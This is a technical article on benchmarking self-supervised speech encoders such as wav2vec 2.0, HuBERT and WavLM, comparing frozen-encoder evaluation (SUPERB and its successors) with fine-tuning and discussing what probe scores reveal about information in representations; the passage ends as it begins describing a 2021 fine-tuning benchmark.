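# Evaluating self-supervised speech models with frozen encoders, and what the scores can show

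## Self-supervised speech encoders and the two ways to test them

A self-supervised speech model is a neural network that learns from recordings alone, without transcripts, speaker names or other human labels. It learns by predicting hidden stretches of a recording from the rest. Engineers then reuse the trained network, called the encoder, on tasks for which they have little labelled data. Aalto University's textbook chapter *Self-supervised learning* gives the example of a new language or dialect with a few hours of transcribed speech and far more untranscribed speech. Engineers attach a second model, the head, which turns the encoder's output into an answer. The head is also called a probe, a decoder or a downstream model.

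Researchers compare encoders in two ways. In frozen evaluation, they fix the encoder's weights and train only the head. In fine-tuning, they train both on the same labelled task. Frozen evaluation became standard practice with *SUPERB* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that tests one frozen encoder on ten tasks with small heads. In *WavLM*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) reported the best SUPERB scores of their time but still wrote that a frozen test "cannot show the power of pre-trained models". Whether this objection holds depends on what a frozen score measures.

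### From waveform to vectors

The encoders in common use share one layout. The input is a waveform, usually 16,000 numbers per second. Seven convolutional layers (small filters that slide along the signal) shorten it by a factor of 320, producing one vector for every 20 milliseconds of sound, each computed from a 25-millisecond window. A Transformer then processes this sequence through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a full sequence of its own, in which every vector is recomputed using all the others, so it depends on the whole recording.

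Most families come in two sizes. Base encoders have 12 Transformer layers, vectors of 768 numbers and about 95 million weights. Large encoders have 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and about 317 million weights. A Base encoder turns a ten-second recording of 160,000 samples into 12 sequences of about 500 vectors, or about 4.6 million numbers.

The families differ mainly in what the network has to predict during training. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) hid about half of the time steps and trained the network to distinguish the correct sound unit for each hidden step from 100 wrong ones taken from elsewhere in the same recording. The network learns its inventory of sound units in the same training run.

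*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) trains the network by classification instead of having it pick the correct answer from a set of candidates. A clustering algorithm first sorts all speech frames into groups, and the network then predicts the group number of each hidden frame. The first round clusters ordinary spectral features, and later rounds cluster vectors from the HuBERT model trained in the previous round.

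WavLM uses the same kind of target as HuBERT but mixes noise or a second voice into some recordings, so the network must predict the units of the original speech. WavLM Large was trained on 94,000 hours of audiobooks, podcasts, YouTube recordings and European Parliament sessions.

*data2vec* (Baevski, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) predicts vectors instead of sound units. A "student" network receives the recording with gaps and predicts the averaged upper-layer vectors that a "teacher" network computes from the complete recording. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

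Researchers still usually study these four encoders. *InsideSSL* (Sadok and Alameda-Pineda, 2026) analysed all of them layer by layer, along with the related model UniSpeech.

A family name such as WavLM can cover several checkpoints (released sets of trained weights) that share a design but differ in their training. WavLM Base was trained on 960 hours of audiobooks, while WavLM Base+ is the same network trained for more steps on the 94,000-hour mix. In frozen tests by Chen and colleagues, Base+ identified the right speaker 89.4% of the time, against 84.5% for Base. A ranking of methods can therefore partly reflect differences in training data.

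### The tasks and their error measures

Speech carries several kinds of information at once, and each of the usual tasks tests for one of them. SUPERB's versions of the common tasks are below. The hours of training speech come from *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by SUPERB's developers.

| Task | What the head must output | Dataset | Labelled training speech | Measure |
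|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoneme recognition | The sequence of speech sounds | LibriSpeech (read audiobooks) | 100 hours | Phone error rate |
| Word recognition | The transcript | LibriSpeech | 100 hours | Word error rate |
| Speaker identification | Which of a known set of people is talking | VoxCeleb1 | 318 hours | Accuracy |
| Speaker verification | Whether two recordings come from one person | VoxCeleb1 | 340 hours | Equal error rate |
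| Emotion recognition | Neutral, happy, sad or angry | IEMOCAP | About 4.5 hours | Accuracy |
| Intent classification | The action, object and location in a command | Fluent Speech Commands | 15 hours | Accuracy |
| Slot filling | The meaningful items in a request, with their types | Audio SNIPS | 83 hours | F1 and character error rate |

Word error rate (WER) is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the correct transcript is "turn the lights off" and the system returns "turn lights of", one word is missing and one is wrong, so the WER is 2/4, or 50%. Phone and character error rates apply the same formula to speech sounds and letters. Lower rates are better, and a rate can exceed 100% if the system adds many extra words.

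Speaker verification needs a different measure because the system outputs a similarity score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which two voices count as the same. A stricter threshold accepts fewer impostors but rejects more genuine speakers. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the proportion of impostors accepted equals the proportion of genuine speakers rejected, and again lower is better. Verification is harder than identification in one respect, because the test speakers may not appear in the training data.

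Slot filling has two measures because a system can get the type or the value wrong. In a travel request, the value "Taipei" might have the type "departure city". The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, measures how well the system predicts the types, and the character error rate measures spelling errors in the values.

### Frozen and fine-tuned scores

Write θ for the encoder's weights and θ₀ for the particular weights of a released checkpoint. For a given task, fix a family F of permitted heads, for example all linear layers of the right size. Let E(f, θ) be the test error of head f on top of an encoder with weights θ. Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023), in *Speech Self-Supervised Representation Benchmarking*, define the score that SUPERB reports as the lowest error over the head family, with the encoder held fixed:

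frozen score = min over f in F of E(f, θ₀)

Fine-tuning also searches over the encoder's weights, within the set Θ of all values they could take:

fine-tuned score = min over f in F and θ in Θ of E(f, θ)

On these definitions, the ideal score with fine-tuning is never worse than with a frozen encoder, provided both use the same head family. The checkpoint's weights θ₀ belong to Θ, so the fine-tuning search covers every combination of encoder and head that the frozen search covers. Partial fine-tuning, which updates only some layers, searches a set between {θ₀} and Θ, so its ideal score lies between the other two.

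The head in a frozen test usually takes input from more than the last layer. In SUPERB, its input at each time step t is the weighted sum Σ α_l · h_t^l, where h_t^l is the vector from layer l and the layer weights α_l are non-negative and add up to 1. The layer weights are trained together with the head, separately for each task, so they count as part of f. One reason to use every layer is that the last one can be a poor summary. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda found that the vectors of wav2vec 2.0 Base lose most of their variety in the top layers, while those of HuBERT and WavLM keep it. The simplest head, a single linear layer usually applied after averaging the vectors over time, is called a linear probe.

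In practice nobody computes either minimum. Training lowers the loss on labelled training data, which stands in for the test error, and it starts from one set of weights without any guarantee of reaching the best ones. Fine-tuning can therefore do worse than training a head on a frozen encoder. A linear head for four emotions on 768-number vectors has about 3,100 weights. Fine-tuning a Base encoder for the same task adds some 95 million, with four and a half hours of labelled speech to train them. Many settings of that many weights fit the training recordings and fail on new ones, which is overfitting. Large early updates, driven by a head that is still random, may also erase what the encoder learned in pre-training, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The Aalto University chapter covers both problems and lists remedies, including a lower learning rate for the encoder, unfreezing it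 gradually from the top, and LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and trains a small low-rank update to them.

The published recipes show that developers take these risks seriously. For wav2vec 2.0, Baevski and colleagues trained only the output layer for the first 10,000 updates, never updated the convolutional layers, and masked parts of the input throughout to delay overfitting. For HuBERT, Hsu and colleagues also kept the convolutional layers fixed, and for each model size and amount of labelled data they searched over the learning rate, its schedule, the number of steps, the length of the initial freeze and the amount of masking. The most cited "fine-tuned" results in speech are therefore from partial fine-tuning. SUPERB's frozen recipe, in contrast, tries a range of learning rates and allows little other tuning. A fine-tuned score therefore depends more on how much tuning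 was done, and a poor one may mean only that the search was too small.

Fine-tuning gives better results than a frozen encoder when labels are plentiful and the training recipe is good. Results for wav2vec 2.0 Base on LibriSpeech allow a fairly clean comparison, since both setups used 100 hours of labelled speech, the clean test set and a 4-gram language model. The frozen encoder reached a WER of 4.79% with SUPERB's two-layer recurrent head, while the fine-tuned encoder reached 3.4% with only a linear layer on top.

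Most published pairs of frozen and fine-tuned scores are hard to compare directly. *Revisiting Self-supervised Learning of Speech Representation from a Mutual Information Perspective* (Liu, Yeh and Glass, 2024) lists a frozen WER of 6.43% for wav2vec 2.0 Base beside a fine-tuned WER of 9.5%. This doesn't show that freezing works better, because the frozen figure comes from 100 hours of labels and LibriSpeech's clean test set, while the fine-tuned figure comes from 10 hours and the harder "other" set.

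Chen and colleagues' case for fine-tuning has the opposite flaw. WavLM Large had an equal error rate (EER) of 3.77% on SUPERB's speaker verification task, where the encoder is frozen, and 0.617% on VoxCeleb1 after they trained the encoder too. But they also used a stronger head, a larger training set and added noise, so it is unclear how much of the sixfold gap came from unfreezing the encoder.

### What a frozen score measures

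It is tempting to read a frozen score as the amount of information that an encoder "has" about phonemes or speakers. Information theory rules this out. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The data processing inequality states that for any function t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

An encoder's output is a function of the waveform, so the 4.6 million numbers that a Base encoder computes from ten seconds of speech cannot hold more information about the words, the speaker or the mood than the 160,000 samples that went in. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same conclusion for text. It proves that, under a mild assumption, the vectors of the language model BERT contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself.

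Yet encoders clearly help. The 2021 benchmark by Yang and colleagues included a baseline that replaced the encoder with log mel filterbank features, a standard description of the sound's energy in each frequency band. With linear heads, these features gave a phone error rate of 82.0% and a speaker identification accuracy of almost zero. With the same heads, wav2vec 2.0 Base gave 5.7% and 75.2%. The filterbank features did contain the phonemes, since a two-layer recurrent head transcribed words from them with a WER of 23.2%, but the linear head could not extract them.

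Part of that gap arises because the inequality compares whole recordings, whereas the linear head for phonemes receives one vector at a time. A filterbank vector describes a brief slice of sound, while a wav2vec 2.0 vector also draws on everything before and after it. One function of an encoder is to put distant context in a form that a simple head can use.

What differs, then, is accessibility: how easily a simple head can extract a kind of information from a representation. The idea was in use in speech research before SUPERB. *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2020) used linear classifiers to measure the "accessible" phonetic and speaker content of a representation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the idea exact. Choose a family V of allowed predictors. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average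 surprise, −log of the probability given to the correct answer, that any member of V achieves when it sees X, and let H_V(Y) be the lowest it achieves without X. The usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

This is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, but if V is restricted, processing the data can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Decrypting it adds no information in Shannon's sense, but makes it much easier to tell what the message is about. In a frozen test, V is the head family F.

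A toy example shows the effect. Suppose a recording contains only two pieces of information, a and b. The value of a is +1 if the voice is high-pitched in this recording and −1 if it is low, and b is +1 if the speaker's voice is usually high and −1 if it is usually low. All four combinations are equally likely. The task is to say whether the speaker has departed from their usual pitch, a plausible cue to emotion.

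| a (pitch now) | b (usual pitch) | Departed from usual? | a × b |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | no | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | −1 |

The pair (a, b) determines the answer, so it carries one bit of information about it. A linear head, which can only add up multiples of a and b, does no better on average surprise than ignoring both and always predicting 50%, so its usable information is zero. If it has to answer yes or no, though, it can get three of the four cases right, so it beats chance on accuracy but not on average surprise.

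If an encoder outputs only a × b, the linear head is always right, and usable information rises from zero to one bit. But total information falls from two bits to one, because the product no longer shows whether the person's voice is usually high. On the second task, which is to predict this, the frozen score drops from perfect to chance, and no head of any size can raise it. An encoder that outputs a, b and a × b preserves all the information in the recording, and a linear head solves both tasks.

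So high and low frozen scores differ in what they prove. Liu and colleagues spell out the reason. If a head q, trained on vectors Z, predicts labels Y with average surprise E[−log q(Y|Z)], then

I(Z; Y) ≥ H(Y) − E[−log q(Y|Z)]

and the shortfall is exactly the distance between the head's predictions and the best possible ones. A head that does well on held-out data proves that the information is in the vectors. A head that does badly may mean that the information is gone or only that the head could not reach it.

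Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers who want to estimate information should use the strongest probe available, contrary to the custom of keeping probes simple. But a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about the representation, since it would do just as well on the original sentence. They therefore urged researchers to define and measure "ease of extraction" instead. Similarly, in speech, any encoder that kept the relevant information would score as well as any other if heads and labels were unlimited. Frozen evaluation can tell such encoders apart only because its heads are limited, and researchers must choose that limit.

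How much the choice of head matters seems to depend on the task. Liu and colleagues found that it hardly matters for phonemes. On the last layer of wav2vec 2.0 Base, a linear head recovered 3.50 bits and a three-layer network recovered 3.52, and wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM ranked in the same order with both heads.

In *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) tested XLS-R, a multilingual encoder with 24 layers, on telling 76 words apart. The true information about a word cannot increase from one layer to the next, but the linear head's estimate of it peaked in the middle layers and then declined. A small non-linear network recovered more than the linear head. Fine-tuning, which here meant freezing the layers up to a given point and training all those above it, recovered the most, so the later layers still held the word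 information in a form that a linear head could not extract.

Choi and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a larger probe. Fine-tuning beat the linear head at every layer on their information estimate, but its accuracy was slightly lower at the early layers.

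## SUPERB (2021): one frozen encoder, ten tasks, small heads

A frozen score depends on the head, so two encoders' scores are comparable only if the heads match. Before 2021 they rarely did. Yang and colleagues (2024) describe how three well-known encoders were tested. Wav2vec 2.0 was fine-tuned to transcribe LibriSpeech. TERA, which learns to restore hidden parts of a spectrogram, supplied the input to a conventional recognition system. APC, which learns to predict upcoming frames, was tested by how well a linear classifier could tell phonemes apart from its output. These results could not show which encoder was best. Most groups also tested few tasks. The original papers on wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and data2vec tested their speech encoders only on speech recognition.

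Language model researchers already had GLUE, a fixed set of tasks on which anyone could test a model. SUPERB (Speech processing Universal PERformance Benchmark) brought the idea to speech. Yang and colleagues chose ten tasks that cover an utterance's words, speaker, meaning and emotion. They used public datasets, each task's established evaluation procedures, and limited amounts of labelled data.

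### The protocol

SUPERB's software runs each recording through the frozen encoder, keeps the output of every layer and merges the layers into the weighted sum introduced above:

h̃_t = Σ α_l · h_t^l

Take an encoder with three layers and vectors of two numbers. At some time step the layers output (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 6). If training for speaker identification settles on layer weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the head receives

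0.5 · (4, 0) + 0.3 · (2, 2) + 0.2 · (0, 6) = (2.6, 1.8)

Training for phoneme recognition might produce weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the head would then receive (0.8, 4.6) from the same three vectors. The same layer weights apply at every time step and every position in the vector, so the weighted sum adds only 12 trainable numbers per task for a Base encoder with 12 layers. In tests that Yang and colleagues published in 2024, the weighted sum mostly outperformed the last layer alone.

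For each pair of encoder and task, the software then trains the layer weights and the prescribed head once at each learning rate from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁷, in steps of a factor of ten. The learning rate sets the size of each update. The reported test score comes from the best run.

This search matters more than it may seem. The 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues lists speaker identification accuracy at four learning rates:

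| Learning rate | wav2vec 2.0 Base | HuBERT Base |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Training broke down | 81.42% |
| 0.01 | 74.28% | 81.01% |
| 0.001 | 75.18% | 70.09% |
| 0.0001 (the software's default) | 66.72% | 67.37% |

At a learning rate of 0.001, wav2vec 2.0 leads by five points, and at 0.01 HuBERT leads by almost seven. If both encoders had to use the same rate, the choice of rate would decide which one scored higher. The search picks the best rate for each encoder, and HuBERT scores 81.42% to wav2vec 2.0's 75.18%.

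### Ten tasks and their heads

| Task | Dataset | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Phoneme recognition | LibriSpeech | Linear layer at each time step |
| Keyword spotting | Speech Commands | Average over time, then a linear layer |
| Speaker identification | VoxCeleb1 | Average over time, then a linear layer |
| Intent classification | Fluent Speech Commands | Average over time, then a linear layer |
| Emotion recognition | IEMOCAP | Average over time, then a linear layer |
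| Word recognition | LibriSpeech | Two-layer BLSTM with 1,024 units |
| Slot filling | Audio SNIPS | Two-layer BLSTM with 1,024 units |
| Speaker verification | VoxCeleb1 | x-vector network |
| Speaker diarization | LibriMix | One-layer LSTM with 512 units |
| Query by example | QUESST 2014, English part | None |

In keyword spotting, the head sorts short recordings into ten command words, silence and "unknown". In diarization, the system works out who is speaking at each moment in artificial mixtures of two voices. The score is the diarization error rate, roughly the share of speech time that the system gets wrong. In query by example, the system receives a spoken search term and finds the recordings that contain it. The score is the maximum term weighted value (MTWV), which balances missed matches against false alarms, and higher is better.

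Yang and colleagues chose linear heads for the five tasks that such heads could solve. Unlike the other four, the phoneme head has to output a sequence. It trains with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a loss that needs the correct sequence of sounds but not their timing, because it adds up the probabilities of all the ways to spread that sequence over the time steps. The 2024 description gives this head two consecutive linear layers, which together can compute only what a single linear layer can.

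Word recognition uses a BLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sequence forwards and backwards and so can combine evidence from distant time steps. It also trains with CTC, on letters. Slot filling reuses the same head. The developers insert special symbols into the transcript around each meaningful item, so that "Taipei" stands between two markers for "departure city", and the head learns to output the markers as if they were letters.

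Developers first train the x-vector network for speaker verification to identify the speakers in the training set. They then discard its predictions and keep an internal vector as a summary of the voice. The system treats two recordings as coming from the same person if the angle between their vectors is small enough. This also works for people not in the training set.

In diarization, the numbering of the two speakers is arbitrary, so the loss uses whichever of the two possible numberings better fits the head's output. Query by example involves no training. An algorithm called dynamic time warping stretches and compresses the search term in time to find its best match within each recording. The developers run it on each layer separately with several distance measures, then pick the layer and measure that work best together on a development set.

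SUPERB's heads vary widely in size. Zaiem and colleagues, who rebuilt several of them, counted 7.0 million weights in the x-vector network and 39.9 million in the word recognition BLSTM, against about 3,100 in the linear head for emotions. The BLSTM is 42% as large as the Base encoder. A SUPERB word score therefore measures what a fairly powerful recurrent network can learn from 100 hours of labelled speech, while a phoneme score measures what a linear map can extract.

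### The 2021 scores

Yang and colleagues tested 13 encoders and a log mel filterbank baseline. One of the encoders was wav2vec, the 2019 predecessor of wav2vec 2.0. The older model has only convolutional layers and 32.5 million weights.

| Task and measure | Filterbanks | wav2vec | wav2vec 2.0 Large | HuBERT Base | HuBERT Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonemes, error rate (%) | 82.01 | 31.58 | 4.75 | 5.41 | 3.53 |
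| Keywords, accuracy (%) | 8.63 | 95.59 | 96.66 | 96.30 | 95.29 |
| Speaker identification, accuracy (%) | 0.09 | 56.56 | 86.14 | 81.42 | 90.33 |
| Intent, accuracy (%) | 9.10 | 84.92 | 95.28 | 98.34 | 98.76 |
| Emotion, accuracy (%) | 35.39 | 59.79 | 65.64 | 64.92 | 67.62 |
| Words, WER without a language model (%) | 23.18 | 15.86 | 3.75 | 6.42 | 3.62 |
| Slot filling, F1 (%) | 69.64 | 76.37 | 87.11 | 88.53 | 89.81 |
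| Speaker verification, EER (%) | 9.56 | 7.99 | 5.65 | 5.11 | 5.98 |
| Diarization, error rate (%) | 10.05 | 9.90 | 5.62 | 5.88 | 5.75 |
| Query by example, MTWV | 0.0058 | 0.0485 | 0.0489 | 0.0736 | 0.0353 |

HuBERT Large scored best on six of the ten tasks, including phoneme recognition, speaker identification and word recognition. Adding a language model lowered its word error rate to 2.94%. HuBERT Base scored best on speaker verification and query by example, and wav2vec 2.0 Large on keyword spotting and diarization.

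Some of these differences are tiny. The older wav2vec beats HuBERT Large on keyword spotting by 0.3 points, or about nine of the 3,081 test recordings. A later significance analysis by the same group found that several of the gaps between top encoders could be due to chance.

In the table, a linear head fails with filterbanks, but for the tasks that average over time, part of this failure is probably an artefact of preprocessing. A common preprocessing step shifts each frequency band to a mean of zero and scales it to a fixed variance. If the software normalises each recording separately, the average over time is zero for every recording. The head receives only that average, so its input is the same for every recording and it can do no better than guessing. *MiniSUPERB* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which leaves out this step, lists an accuracy of 20.06% for filterbanks on SUPERB's speaker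 identification task.

The 2021 figures fit this explanation. The speaker identification accuracy of 0.085% is seven correct answers in 8,251 test recordings, about what guessing among VoxCeleb1's 1,251 speakers would give. The keyword score of 8.63% is close to the 8.33% expected from guessing among twelve classes. The encoders do lead on speaker identification, since even wav2vec 2.0 Base reached 75.18%, but by less than the 2021 table suggests.

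With non-linear heads, filterbanks beat several pre-trained encoders. They beat five of the 13 on speaker verification, including TERA, whose EER was 15.89% against 9.56% for filterbanks. They beat four on diarization and another four on slot filling, measured by F1. On word recognition without a language model, they beat PASE+, an encoder trained on 50 hours of speech with several objectives at once. But with a linear head, PASE+ had a phoneme error rate 23 points lower than the filterbanks'. Pre-training had made phonemes easier to classify with a linear head, which didn't help a recurrent head that could recognize them from filterbanks anyway. The wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT encoders beat filterbanks on all ten tasks.

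Comparing training methods on these scores is harder, because the Large encoders were also trained on far more speech, 60,000 hours of audiobooks against 960 for the Base versions. The fairest comparison is between the two Base encoders, which were trained on the same data and are nearly the same size. HuBERT Base beat wav2vec 2.0 Base on all ten tasks, though by only 0.01 points of WER on word recognition.

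### The case for freezing

SUPERB freezes the encoder and prescribes the head, so developers can't improve their scores by designing a better head or putting more effort into fine-tuning. A better score then has to come from the encoder, at least with that head. Zaiem and colleagues later found that other heads change the encoders' ranking on most tasks.

SUPERB froze the encoder mainly to reduce computing, as Yang and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper. Fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 Large with its official recipe takes four to eight GPUs. With the encoder frozen, every SUPERB task runs on one GPU, even with Large encoders and batches of 32 recordings. By 2024 the benchmark covered 33 models and 15 tasks, or 495 combinations, before counting the search over learning rates. Few university groups could have used eight GPUs for each combination, so a benchmark that required fine-tuning would not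 have become a standard.

Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the output, and a backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. Wang and colleagues estimate that the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, so freezing the encoder, which removes its backward pass, saves about two thirds of its computation per step. The GPU also no longer has to store the encoder's intermediate results, which take up much of its memory, for the backward pass.

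The third argument is reuse. A device that spots keywords, recognises its owner and transcribes speech can run one frozen encoder once and pass the result to three small heads. With fine-tuning, each task gets its own copy of the encoder. Ten fine-tuned copies of HuBERT Large would hold about 3.2 billion weights, while a single shared copy holds 317 million, plus the weights in its heads. For someone who plans to build such a system, a frozen score directly measures the performance they will get.

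These arguments do not show that the encoder with the best frozen score is also the best one to fine-tune, and Yang and colleagues did not claim that it is. Their 2021 paper describes freezing as one of two common ways to use a pre-trained model, and in 2024 they wrote that fine-tuning "usually yields better results". They left fine-tuning out of the benchmark because of the resources it requires.

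The 2021 SUPERB paper announced two tracks for its public leaderboard. In the "constrained" track, everyone freezes the encoder and uses the same heads. An "unconstrained" track, to open later, would accept any approach, including fine-tuning and systems with no self-supervised training. By 2023, SUPERB offered two tracks that let entrants choose their own heads, one with a limit on head size and one without. Zaiem and colleagues found that neither had received any submissions.

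They attribute the benchmark's influence to its popularity, which made its heads the default test for any new speech encoder. They worry that developers may then drop designs that do poorly with these heads but would do well with others. They also suspect that weak heads push developers towards needlessly large encoders, because the encoder has to do work that a better head could do.

### Harder tasks and a hidden test set

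SUPERB's recognition tasks use LibriSpeech, which is also the training data for most of the encoders it tests. Tsai, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *SUPERB-SG*, added five tasks that go further afield, again with frozen encoders and the weighted sum:

| Task | Data | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Speech translation | English to German, CoVoST2 | Transformer with three encoder and three decoder layers |
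| Out-of-domain recognition | Spanish, Mandarin, Arabic and spontaneous English | Two-layer BLSTM |
| Voice conversion | Voice Conversion Challenge 2020 | Tacotron 2, a speech synthesis network |
| Speech separation | Mixtures of two LibriSpeech voices | Three-layer BLSTM |
| Speech enhancement | Noisy speech, Voicebank-DEMAND | Three-layer BLSTM |

HuBERT Large had a WER of 3.62% on LibriSpeech, but its average error rate on out-of-domain recognition was 44.08%, compared with 63.58% for filterbanks. On translation, HuBERT Large scored 20.01 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and filterbanks scored 2.32.

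The encoders helped much less on tasks whose output is audio. On separation, filterbanks beat five of the 14 encoders. On enhancement, all the scores were within 0.17 of each other on PESQ, a measure of sound quality that runs from −0.5 to 4.5. Filterbanks scored slightly higher than wav2vec 2.0 Large. The encoders may have helped less because, as Yang and colleagues suggested in 2024, the leading ones output a vector only every 20 milliseconds, while the best enhancement systems work in steps of less than 10. Tsai and colleagues ran each experiment once, with the same random seed, so small gaps in these results mean little.

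Developers can also tune their encoders to a public test set over time. Feng, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *SUPERB @ SLT 2022*, therefore ran a challenge on newly recorded speech that no entrant could see. They recruited 60 speakers to read English sentences and built training, development and test sets of one to five hours each for ten tasks, seven from SUPERB and three from SUPERB-SG. Under the rules in the SUPERB submission template, entrants uploaded their code and weights privately, and the encoder had to return a list of layer outputs for the weighted sum. The organisers then trained the heads. Entrants submitted nine models to the hidden test and five more to the public one.

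WavLM Large came first on the hidden data, as it had on most public tasks. Further down, the order changed. HuBERT Base had beaten wav2vec 2.0 Base on both speaker tasks in public, and it lost both on the hidden set:

| Test | wav2vec 2.0 Base | HuBERT Base |
|---|---|---|
| Identification accuracy, public data | 75.18% | 81.42% |
| Identification accuracy, hidden data | 75.58% | 70.33% |
| Verification EER, public data | 6.02% | 5.11% |
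| Verification EER, hidden data | 13.48% | 13.92% |

The opposite happened on word recognition. The two models had nearly equal error rates on the public test set, 6.43% and 6.42%, but HuBERT's was much lower on the hidden set, 37.25% against 48.85%. It is hard to tell why, because the hidden data differ in speakers, text, recording conditions and amount of labelled speech. The organisers also tried only a few default learning rates per task, and HuBERT's accuracy on speaker identification is sensitive to the learning rate. The verification gap is small enough to be noise.

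In one entry, the developers left the encoder weights unchanged and put silence in front of each recording, a tenth of its length, because earlier work suggested that HuBERT stores speaker information in the vectors for silent stretches. HuBERT Base's EER on speaker verification fell from 13.92% to 12.98%. A frozen encoder's score therefore depends on how the input is prepared, even when the checkpoint and head are fixed.

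To rank entries overall, Feng and colleagues turned each model's results into a single number. For encoder u and task t,

score(u) = 1000 × average over t of [s_t(u) − s_t(filterbanks)] / [s_t(best) − s_t(filterbanks)]

where "best" is the top method on the leaderboard at its launch in October 2021. If a task has several measures, the formula averages them first. Filterbanks score 0 and the best 2021 results score 1,000. On speaker identification, for example, filterbanks had 48.17%, the reference 80.25% and WavLM Large 92.75%, so WavLM Large's value for that task is 44.58 / 32.08 = 1.39. Its total was 1,242, against 957 for HuBERT Large and 784 for HuBERT Base.

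The formula is designed to give more weight to small gains on tasks where the reference barely beats filterbanks, but it gives enhancement too much. The reference and the filterbanks differ by only 0.039 on PESQ, so a PESQ gain of 0.01 adds almost 13 points to the total, while cutting the WER by a full percentage point adds 1.6.

Including the enhancement task changed the ranking. MelHuBERT-10ms, a version of HuBERT that takes spectrograms as input, scored 630 and finished above wav2vec 2.0 Base, which scored 582. But wav2vec 2.0 Base was better on six of the ten tasks, including phoneme and word recognition, both speaker tasks and translation. Without enhancement, the same formula gives wav2vec 2.0 Base 653 and MelHuBERT-10ms 527.

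### MiniSUPERB

Even with frozen encoders, testing one model on SUPERB takes several days. The reason is that the software runs the encoder afresh at every training step, although its output for a given recording never changes. Wang and colleagues write the cost as

SUPERB: C_U × S + 3 × C_D × S

MiniSUPERB: C_U × S_f + 3 × C_D × S_m

Here C_U and C_D are the amounts of computation in one forward pass through the encoder and the head, and the factor of 3 covers the head's forward and backward passes. S is the number of training steps in SUPERB, S_m is the smaller number in MiniSUPERB, and S_f is the number of steps needed to run the encoder over the data once. MiniSUPERB computes the encoder's output once and stores it on disk, so S_f replaces the much larger S in the compute-heavy first term.

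MiniSUPERB also keeps only four tasks (word recognition, speaker identification, enhancement and separation), uses a tenth of the training data and shrinks the recurrent heads. For WavLM Large, the computation on these four tasks falls by about 97%, from 3.3 × 10¹⁸ to 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. However, MiniSUPERB needs more storage. For word recognition, the stored output of a Large encoder takes 354 gigabytes even with a tenth of the data, while the recordings take 1.3 gigabytes. Speaker identification needs only 3 gigabytes, because its head uses the output's average over time and the software can store just that average.

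Wang and colleagues ranked ten encoders plus filterbanks and compared the order with SUPERB's. Their ranking from word recognition and speaker identification alone had a Spearman correlation of 0.954 with the ranking in the 2021 paper. Their ranking from all four tasks had a correlation of 0.982 with the challenge ranking. Two swaps between neighbours among the eleven entries produce this value, since 1 − 6 × 4 / (11 × 120) = 0.982. The swaps were between wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large, and between TERA and modified CPC, an early encoder with 1.8 million weights.

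The agreement is high partly because the entries differ so much, with WERs ranging from 59% for filterbanks to 7% for some encoders. Almost any reasonable test would order most of them correctly. The agreement is less useful to a developer comparing two strong encoders, and one of the two swaps was between such a pair.

The ranking also depends on having enough labelled data. When Wang and colleagues cut the training data to 1%, the order of the models on word recognition hardly changed, but accuracy on speaker identification dropped sharply. WavLM Base+ fell from 61.48% to 3.62%, behind wav2vec 2.0 Base at 4.13%. The order on separation no longer matched SUPERB's.

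## The 2021 benchmark that fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT

SUPERB's developers left out fine-tuning because of the computation it requires. A few months later, in *A Fine-tuned Wav2vec 2.0/HuBERT Benchmark for Speech Emotion Recognition*, Wang, Boumadane and Heba (2021) fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT encoders for emotion recognition, speaker verification and understanding spoken commands. They conclude that fine-tuned encoders represent emotion, voices and meaning better than frozen ones.

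The gains from fine-tuning look large. HuBERT Large's accuracy at recognizing emotions rose from 67.62% frozen to 73.01% fine-tuned. The EER of wav2vec 2.0 Base on speaker verification fell from 6.02% to 2.77%. On SLURP, a dataset of requests to a home assistant, HuBERT Large's accuracy at identifying the user's intent rose from 74.42% to 89.38%. The accuracy of wav2vec 2.0 Large on the same task rose from 3.88% to about 86%, but training did not converge in the frozen run.

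Wang and colleagues tested both frozen and fine-tuned encoders themselves only on SLURP. For emotion and speaker verification, they copied the frozen scores from SUPERB's 2021 paper, so freezing was only one of several differences between the two sets of scores. The study's evidence that freezing limits encoders' performance, or that frozen benchmarks rank them in the wrong order, is therefore weaker than these figures suggest. Other researchers often cite it as proof of the first claim, and sometimes of the second.

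### How they fine-tuned

The benchmark covers the Base and Large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, plus three checkpoints already fine-tuned to transcribe LibriSpeech's 960 hours. Wang and colleagues trained each one in two ways. Entire fine-tuning updates all the encoder's weights, while partial fine-tuning updates only the Transformer and keeps the convolutional layers at the input fixed, as in the original wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT recipes.

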